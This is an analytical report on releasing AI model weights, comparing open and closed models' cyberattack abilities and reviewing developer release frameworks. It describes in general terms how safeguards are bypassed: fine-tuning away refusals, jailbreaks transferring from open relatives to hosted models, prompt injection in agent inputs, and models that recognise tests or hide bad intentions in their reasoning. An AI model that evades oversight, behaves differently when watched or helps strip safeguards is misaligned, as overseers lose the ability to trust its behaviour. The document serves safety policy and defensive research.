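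Cyber ability jumped in April 2026 with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would match them. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and a centre within NIST tested Moonshot's new model that July. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 real browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average.

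By September the gap had narrowed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and competes with Z.AI, but Barry's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the top open model for cyber ability is consistent with their concern.

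### What avoiding monitoring really costs

These lags probably overstate how much capability a misuser loses by choosing an open model over a closed one. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but a paying customer faces filters and may lose the account partway through an attack. AISI also believes it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

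Price is a smaller obstacle to misuse than one might expect. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run at the network attack would cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those prices are for copies hosted by the developers, who can keep logs for all four models. Someone who wants to misuse a model without leaving records has to buy or rent enough hardware for a very large model and know how to run it. That may be a bigger obstacle for a criminal working alone than a four-month lag in ability, but it would hardly hinder a state agency.

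On current estimates, a developer that keeps a frontier model closed can expect its new abilities to stay out of unmonitored use for about three to seven months. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare. A developer whose closed model is already weaker than the best open one does not get this time, though it can still catch careless users.

### The case for use that nobody monitors

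Most people who avoid a developer's monitoring have good reasons. If Meta logged the clinic company's patient consultations, for example, there would be another record that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Removing names from the logs doesn't fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that the times and details of activity can identify a person even without a name. The Clio paper describes a trade-off in which a provider that removes more detail from its records to protect privacy can learn less from them.

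Operators can also monitor use without involving the developer. The clinic company can keep its own logs, under the same rules as its other medical records, and check them for signs of misuse. If it finds a phrase that makes the model stop refusing, it can send Meta the phrase without any patient's notes. This monitoring doesn't help when the operator is the one misusing the program.

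## Releasing the weights of a model first offered as a hosted service

A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights already has safety results for it, and perhaps months of logs. Most of those results no longer hold after the weights are released, because they describe the whole service, and the weights are only one part of it.

In a hypothetical example, a hosted model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers. Users of the service therefore get harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests. Anyone who runs the weights without the filter gets them for 10%, and anyone who also trains away the refusals gets them for nearly all. The developer's 1% figure is accurate for the service but too low by a factor of ten or nearly a hundred for the released weights.

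Account checks and logs also help protect a hosted model. Someone searching for a prompt that gets past the refusals leaves a record of failed attempts and may lose their account before they succeed. Once the weights are released, they can try as often as they like on their own machine, so a weakness that was minor on the service can become serious.

When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026, it credited the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. If Meta had published the model's weights, only the effects of the filtered data would have been hard for downloaders to undo.

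### What the developer has to test again

Before publishing weights, a developer needs new results for:

- Refusals with no filter, and with standing instructions that someone else wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that users could override such instructions more easily in gpt-oss than in o4-mini, a closed model. In one test, users tried to trick the model into saying "access granted". The larger gpt-oss model held out 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%.
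- Refusals after fine-tuning, both the ordinary kind and deliberate attempts to remove them.
- The most dangerous abilities that a skilled attacker could add with further training.
- Compressed copies. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but the two Apple computers that Meta recommends have about one terabyte of memory between them, so their owners have to run a smaller form. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers compressed copies, and Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety.
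- The model with tools and documents that other people attach, since it can use information it never learned.
- Uses that the developer advises against. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard only for classifying content. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes safety results for it as a chatbot, because people can use open weights that way whatever the developer recommends.

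Developers have rarely reported testing a model with hostile fine-tuning before release. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the leading open-weight models, they knew of such tests only for gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had no hosted version of gpt-oss to learn from, so it tried to do what an attacker would do after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, to see whether it would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

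They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further on relevant material and on using a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking challenges. They published none of these versions.

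OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. For the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. The table shows the fine-tuned gpt-oss's results alongside expert scores from OpenAI's model card.

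| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the expert baseline (about 20%) |
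| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not given |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | Not compared | Not measured |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | Not measured |

In the model card, o3 scores higher than gpt-oss on tacit knowledge as well. The card covers the release version of gpt-oss, while the study used a slightly earlier one, which may explain why their results differ.

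Further training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. It mostly failed at those for general reasons, such as spending too long on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Its success rate rose only slowly with repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program's code offline, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

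OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open models could already do in biology, and published the weights. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) had made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as most urgent. The recommendations it turned down included using stronger agent software in all the tests.

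The study is biased in both directions. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so rival open models look weaker than an attacker could make them, and the study overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. But their training data was fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than they did. That matters most for the conclusion that the model stayed below High, which doesn't depend on the comparison with rival models.

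The conclusion about marginal risk also depended on when the tests were done. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, publishing gpt-oss would have appeared to add more risk.

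### What newer models have changed

gpt-oss matters less now that attackers can download much stronger open models. Those models have also made the study's findings about what open models can do out of date, especially for cyberattacks. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By September 2026, Kimi K3 had finished a simulated network attack and GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. The tests were different, but that doesn't explain such a large change.

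An open model may also have passed OpenAI's High level for cyber ability, which gpt-oss stayed below. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model from February 2026, as High. Four months later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

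Fine-tuning for hacking added little to gpt-oss because the model was poor at long tasks of any kind. Newer models are much better at long tasks, and a lack of specialised knowledge may now be what limits them. Fine-tuning would therefore probably add more now, but a developer would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

A developer that copied OpenAI's comparison today would measure its model against GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss could pass. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

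### How Meta tested Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a better example of a hosted model that became an open one. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which PyTorch says was meant to make it more robust against misuse when it runs without external guardrails. Since further training changes a model's weights, the published weights can't be identical to those of the Muse Spark 1.2 that customers had used since August.

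Results for hosted 1.2 are therefore only indirect evidence about the open model, even before anyone modifies it. The extra training probably made refusals more reliable, but it could also have made the model refuse harmless requests or do worse at some tasks. Customers who move from the hosted version need to repeat their own tests.

Meta announced that the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release and that the results showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta didn't say in the announcement whether it tested only the published model or also versions it had trained to be harmful. If it tested only the published model, the results would show how the model behaves when nobody has modified it, but the main worry with open weights is that people will retrain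 the model to be harmful.

Publishing the full report after the weights is another weakness. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical, biological and cyber risks for a hosted model, so Meta can still act if an outsider finds a mistake in it. With Muse Spark Open, outsiders will be able to find mistakes in the full report only after people have downloaded the weights. OpenAI published its fine-tuning study in the same month as gpt-oss, and had shown an early draft to outside reviewers while it could still change its release plans.

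### What a hosted period can reveal

Hosting a model first could reveal some problems that laboratory tests miss. Casper and colleagues recommend opening a model in stages because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or plans before the final step. Ten weeks of real traffic can show which harmful requests the model answers, which harmless ones it refuses, and what kinds of abuse nobody thought to test for.

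A developer can learn more if it also offers fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release would not normally want to restrict what customers train on during the hosted stage. People with bad intentions then have little reason to disguise their training data, and the developer gets a more realistic view of what they would do with the weights. The drawback is that the developer helps some of them for a while, though it can still close their accounts.

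How much a hosted period reveals depends on its length. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 for 71 days before it published the related open model, whereas Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max within a week of offering it through an API. If a kind of abuse occurs at random once a month on average, and the developer always notices it, it has a 91% chance of appearing at least once in 71 days and a 21% chance in seven. Alibaba's week would therefore have been a poor safety test, though the company doesn't seem to have presented it as one.

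Z.AI also hosted GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but staging a release doesn't by itself make a model's safeguards strong. Simple techniques still bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of the tests Fasano and colleagues ran.

Even a long hosted period may not reveal careful misusers, because they avoid services that keep logs. If the developer has announced that it will release the weights, they can wait for them. Meta announced its plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching the model. From then on, a lack of misuse in the logs was weak evidence that nobody wanted to misuse the model. Logs also can't show how the model will behave after someone retrains it.

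A hosted period is a test only if a bad result can stop the release. Meta made its promise before it could have learned much from public use. It later added safety training, so the decision may have been less final than it sounded, but Meta hasn't said whether anything in its logs prompted this.

### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard for open weights is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little more training can remove the refusals. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

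O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one model on the full dataset. For the others, they removed documents about biology that someone could use to cause harm.

The filter worked in two steps. First, a program kept every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of specialist terms. This cleared about 91% of documents with very little computation. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the main training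 data.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering the training data with harmless multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, compared with a quarter for random guessing. The filtered models did much worse, but performed no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

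This is a good result, but 300 million fragments is only about one two-thousandth of the models' original training data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, the attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is roughly a working day on one Nvidia H100 and perhaps $25 in rent. Casper and colleagues similarly say that even thousands of steps of tampering may cost only tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text may be harder for an attacker than running the training, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

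Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information there, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. A model that lacks this knowledge may search less well than one that has it, as a layperson does compared with an expert, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

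OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't get the same cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology once refusals were removed from both. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is much milder than removing a subject. But it does show that a developer can't claim filtering worked without measuring its effect.

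Filtering also won't work equally well for every danger. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field. It has done little against general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking is particularly awkward because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and a coding model without it would be less useful for securing software. That limits what filtering could do for a model like Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for coding.

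### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned dangerous material. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for harm, measures how much of the harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less of it. The training also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, which requires different changes to the weights.

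*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method for making both refusals and safeguards against dangerous knowledge harder to remove. The researchers reported that it was the first such method to withstand their own attacks. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which other researchers ran harsher tests and found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, damaged unrelated abilities and made the model's writing less fluent. They left TAR out of their own comparison because of these problems and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

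TAR was not unusual. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but that when other people attack the best defences, they last only several hundred steps. This gap can arise without any dishonesty, because a defence trained against one kind of attack can resist that kind but fail when someone changes the data, the learning rate or the method.

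The claims are also hard to compare because each research group chooses its own attacks and measures, which *TamperBench* (2026) describes as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". The paper introduces a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Shared tests should make it harder for weak defences to look strong, though developers could learn to pass these nine attacks and still fail against others.

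For now, a developer about to publish weights should assume that a capable attacker can remove any refusals trained into them. Tamper-resistant training may still deter people with little skill or patience, but it isn't a good reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without it.

### What an open version reveals about closed relatives

Publishing one model can also affect the safety of another that stays closed. Muse Spark Open comes from the same pretrained model as the hosted Muse Spark 1.3, and Muse Glimmer was trained to imitate Muse Spark. Someone trying to bypass 1.3's safeguards could test attacks on Muse Spark Open without risking an account ban, then try the best ones on Meta's service.

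Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well attacks practised on the open version of a hosted model work on the hosted one, but there is evidence from other related models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 ways of getting past refusals on 20 open-weight models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two processed harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made more attacks carry over. This suggests that a distilled model such as Muse Glimmer could be useful for practising attacks on the original, even though it is much smaller.

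In 2023, Zou and colleagues found prompts that bypass refusals by using Vicuna, an open model that others had trained on ChatGPT conversations. The prompts worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna's connection to ChatGPT may explain part of that gap, but Claude 2 may also have been more resistant to such prompts.

Models built from the same base can share traits that no one would think to look for. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. When both models came from the same base, the second named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when their bases differed. The experiment concerns training on another model's output, so it doesn't show that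 Muse Spark Open and 1.3 have the same hidden flaws. But it does suggest that a shared pretrained model can matter in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

If attackers use an open relative to prepare attacks on a hosted model, the developer still has its usual controls over the hosted model. It can also search the open version for weaknesses, or pay others to do so, and fix the closed one before an attacker exploits them. For example, Meta found that the first Muse Spark was vulnerable to instructions hidden in material it reads while working as an agent. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists resistance to such attacks among the aims of the small model's safety training. Outsiders can now check how well that training worked, and any attack that still succeeds is worth trying on the hosted models too.

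An open relative of a hosted model helps safety researchers a lot, because they can study only the hosted model's outputs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model the company had examined before. This makes its good behaviour in tests harder to trust. With the weights of Muse Spark Open, researchers can look for the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, that would be a reason to re-examine 1.3, although 1.3's later training may have altered the behaviour.

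OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, because earlier research had found that models trained this way can learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. This choice helps outside researchers, who can read the reasoning in full and study how well it predicts what the model does. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can compare systems that differ mainly in whether their training data covered a dangerous subject.

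## How existing release rules use capability thresholds

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it announced that the model had met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Such a framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for, the results it treats as too dangerous, and what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Several such frameworks can allow a developer to offer a model as a hosted service but not to release its weights for download.

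### Meta's three risk levels

Meta published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, when it still planned to keep releasing open models (Meta, 2025). The framework starts from catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected company's whole network. Experts work backwards from each catastrophe to the chains of events that could lead to it, called threat scenarios, and then to the abilities a model would need to help bring them about. Meta rates a model by how much it would help.

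The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, keeps three levels but changes their triggers and consequences.

| Level | Trigger in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Trigger in April 2026 | Response in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
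| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (since 2026, "moderate or lower") | No significant help | Release | Relevant abilities, but no substantial contribution | Deploy |

In the April version, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor.

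The new responses are less of a retreat from the old ones than their names suggest. In 2025 Meta could release a high-risk model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate, and it could resume work on a critical one once it had found adequate mitigations. In April 2026 it still required mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate before deployment. Meta dropped its explicit promise to pause development while it investigated a critical result, but it also made the critical level easier to reach, because a model can now qualify during development as one material factor among several.

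Meta also changed the baseline it compares a model with. Both versions cover only "net new" outcomes. The 2025 version defined these as outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. If those tools include other companies' models, each strong open release by a rival could remove an outcome from the framework. In the April version, the baseline is a world with existing tools but no general-purpose AI, so rivals' releases no longer have this effect. The new baseline is closer to a test of absolute risk than of marginal risk.

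However, the April version isn't consistent about this. Meta also relies on uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task compared with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group can use GLM-5.3, a Meta model of similar strength will show little uplift, even if both models would help an attacker a great deal. Meta doesn't explain which comparison should take priority when the two give different results.

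By October 2026 Meta's rules had a third name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark Open in line with this framework, which covers the most severe risks. The announcement doesn't give the thresholds, which may have changed along with the name, so it isn't safe to assume that Muse Spark Open passed the April rules.

### How the planned deployment affects the rating

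In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the April framework, Meta promises to apply the same standards to open, API and closed releases. But the tests differ because Meta rates each model for a planned deployment, before adding safeguards. The deployment types are internal use, access for a few vetted outsiders, trials with a small percentage of users, closed release and open release.

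Meta's testers assume that an attacker using a closed release can send prompts through an API and knows the best tricks for getting past refusals, and that an attacker using an open-weight release can also train the model further. Meta therefore promises that before it publishes a model's weights or offers a fine-tuning service, it will train the model on dangerous skills itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. This resembles OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

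The cyber tests build on one another:

- For internal use, Meta tests the base model.
- For its own apps and for API access, it also gives the model tools and software that help it work as an agent.
- For open weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning, it does all of this and fine-tunes the model as well.

The tests for open weights include all the tests for a hosted service, so a model that reaches a threshold when hosted should also reach it when its weights are released.

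Meta may also consider the resources misuse would require, including computing power. For a very large model, this could favour publishing the weights. But hardware gets cheaper and people compress models, so misuse can become easier after the weights are published.

The planned deployment also determines which mitigations are possible. When a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta promises to test it again with whatever system-level safeguards are available, such as filters, rate limits, identity checks and logs. It will also consider giving defenders access first. The safeguards could bring a hosted model back down to moderate, but an attacker using published weights can leave them all out, so the reduction would have to come from the weights themselves.

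Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are open, because someone else can retrain the model. For biological risks, Meta gives an example of what it would accept from a model above the moderate level. The model would refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. Meta may require more where the deployment adds risk. A high risk rating probably rules out open release in most cases, although the framework does not ban it.

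### A worked example of the 75% rule

Meta's most precise threshold concerns cyberattacks. Its testers first give the model simple challenges without hints, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine or solving a puzzle from a hacking competition. They measure pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the score is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower and doesn't need to run harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high for that deployment and holds the deployment back until the harder tests are complete.

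Suppose Meta tests a model first as a hosted service without fine-tuning, and then for an open-weight release. The categories and scores are invented.

| Category | Hosted service | After fine-tuning by Meta's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on websites | 60% | 68% |
| Codebreaking | 60% | 63% |
| Taking programs apart | 60% | 71% |
| Exploiting memory errors | 60% | 82% |
| Provisional rating | Moderate or lower | High |

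Under this rule, Meta could launch the service but would have to withhold the weights because of one category. The average after fine-tuning is only 71%, so a rule based on averages would have allowed their release.

The difference between 60% and 82% is smaller than it looks. If every challenge in a category is equally hard and the model solves it with probability *p* on each attempt, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A score of 60% corresponds to a *p* of about 9%, and 82% to about 16%. The 75% trigger corresponds to about 13%, or roughly one success in eight attempts. So fine-tuning has to raise *p* by only about half to move the model from 60% to the trigger.

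The harder tests then determine whether the provisional rating stands. Meta would confirm it if, for example, the model completed an attack on a realistic corporate network from start to finish, at least once in ten attempts and without setting off standard alarms, or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta would then need mitigations that still work on published weights. If the hypothetical model does neither, Meta can lower the rating and publish the weights, provided the model also passes the tests for fraud, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

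In July 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Meta's example uses the same success rate but adds the condition about alarms, and the networks may differ in difficulty. A Meta model as capable as the best open models of 2026 might therefore get a high rating for open release, even though people can already download similar models.

The hosted service passes only because it doesn't offer fine-tuning. If Meta let customers fine-tune the model, it would have to run the same tests as for open weights, and would find the same 82%. When Meta later assessed its safeguards, it would take into account that customers never hold the resulting weights.

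The hosted version passes under Meta's cyber rules, which explicitly tie the rating to the deployment in question. One could object that it fails Meta's general definition of moderate risk, which requires that a model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". If Meta already intends to open the model later, open release is surely one of those scenarios.

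The example also shows a gap in security. Meta promises heightened protection against theft for models rated high. The hosted version is rated moderate, so it gets the baseline protection that applies to all frontier models, and anything beyond that depends on the deployment strategy. But a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights to get the version that scores 82%.

A more basic weakness is that the score after fine-tuning depends on how well Meta's testers fine-tune the model. If they had reached 74% instead of 82%, the weights would have passed without any harder tests, and an outsider with better data could have fine-tuned the model past 75% a month later. Meta keeps some test questions away from the teams that train its models, which should stop those teams from tuning a model to the test, but it doesn't prevent scores that are too low because the testers fine-tuned the model poorly.

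### Who decides, and what Meta publishes

In 2025 an unnamed leadership team at Meta approved releases. The company's April 2026 framework gives the responsibility to two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign the risk level. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. An internal team reviews the process, and the board of directors oversees it. Meta was developing a way for employees to report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

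Naming the executives makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also promotes Meta's models in public, and no outside body can block a release.

Meta has to publish a preparedness report on each frontier model it releases, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It has to update the report "promptly" if circumstances change enough to alter the assessment, and Meta gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. The report must include evidence of risks seen in earlier deployments, so incidents from a hosted period should appear in it. However, the rule doesn't require Meta to update the report before an open release, so it could publish the weights on a Monday and the updated report that Friday.

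Meta announced its new framework on 8 April, the day it launched the first Muse Spark. It had therefore tested the model before outsiders could read the revised thresholds, so the framework wasn't an advance commitment for that model.

Meta's framework may not cover some releases. It applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, and models at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer would need more than 500 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it would have to qualify through its capabilities instead. A developer that keeps its large models closed and opens its small ones could therefore end up applying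 its strictest release rules mainly to models it doesn't open.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, to accompany the general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. They adopt its "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. They ask how the safety margin should change when a developer can't control the model after release.

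They propose a lower threshold for open weights because the same ability is more dangerous when more people have it. They consider four kinds of user: ordinary people with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one computer, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A hosted service can exclude some of these users, but all four can download published weights. Ordinary users can also download the uncensored versions that professional teams publish, so a developer can't justify a release by arguing that most people wouldn't know how to modify the model.

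Tse and colleagues judge a model's danger by its abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and who is likely to misuse it. They weigh this danger against society's resilience, such as how quickly companies repair software or whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds the resilience. Developers then put the model in one of three zones.

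| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of public feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Opens access in stages, limits it to vetted users, or hosts the model while it evaluates an open release |
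| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

The green zone is a demanding standard because it covers the worst version of a model that someone else might make. The yellow zone gives a developer that alternates between open and closed releases a reason to host a model for a time. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are released, Tse and colleagues rely on platforms and other organisations to limit the damage.

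Under the framework, developers should also retest the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, later training, architecture, tools or "release mode" materially changes, instead of relying on earlier assessments. A model in the green zone as a hosted service would therefore need a new assessment if it were offered as a download. Tse and colleagues call for this new testing before deployment, whereas Meta's duty is to update a report.

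The amount of testing depends on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuing monitoring. One on a par with them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. Because open models usually trail closed ones by some months, few would face the strictest requirements. A very dangerous model could also count as well below the frontier if closed models had advanced far enough. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up over successive releases.

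The main weakness of Tse and colleagues' proposal is its lack of numerical thresholds. They want developers to reach an overall judgement on all the factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Under Meta's cyber rule, an outsider who learned that a model scored 82% would know what the developer had to do next. Tse and colleagues' proposal has no equivalent, and a user can't predict how a developer will judge society's resilience next year.

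Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how the framework might work, though the release came three months before it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. They present this as a good example of staging but don't say which zone the model was in. Given what Fasano and colleagues found when they tested GLM-5.3, it isn't obvious that the model belonged in the green zone.

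Neither framework treats release status as a major factor in loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Meta expects the risk to be similar for every kind of deployment, including internal use. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

### OpenAI, Thinking Machines and an academic scheme

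The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Publishing an existing model's weights counts as a significant change that can make its earlier safety reports inapplicable, so OpenAI would have to reassess the model.

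OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High capabilities and without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. An open-weight release by one company can therefore lead another to loosen its requirements. Meta's April framework has no such clause, though an uplift study with a strong open model in the control group could have a similar effect.

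Thinking Machines puts more emphasis on timing in its July 2026 proposal. The company advises waiting until defenders have prepared, so a model that fails now could pass later with the same abilities. This could also happen under Tse and colleagues' approach if society became more resilient. For its own Inkling models, Thinking Machines relied on marginal risk, so the standard they had to meet depended on what other developers had already published.

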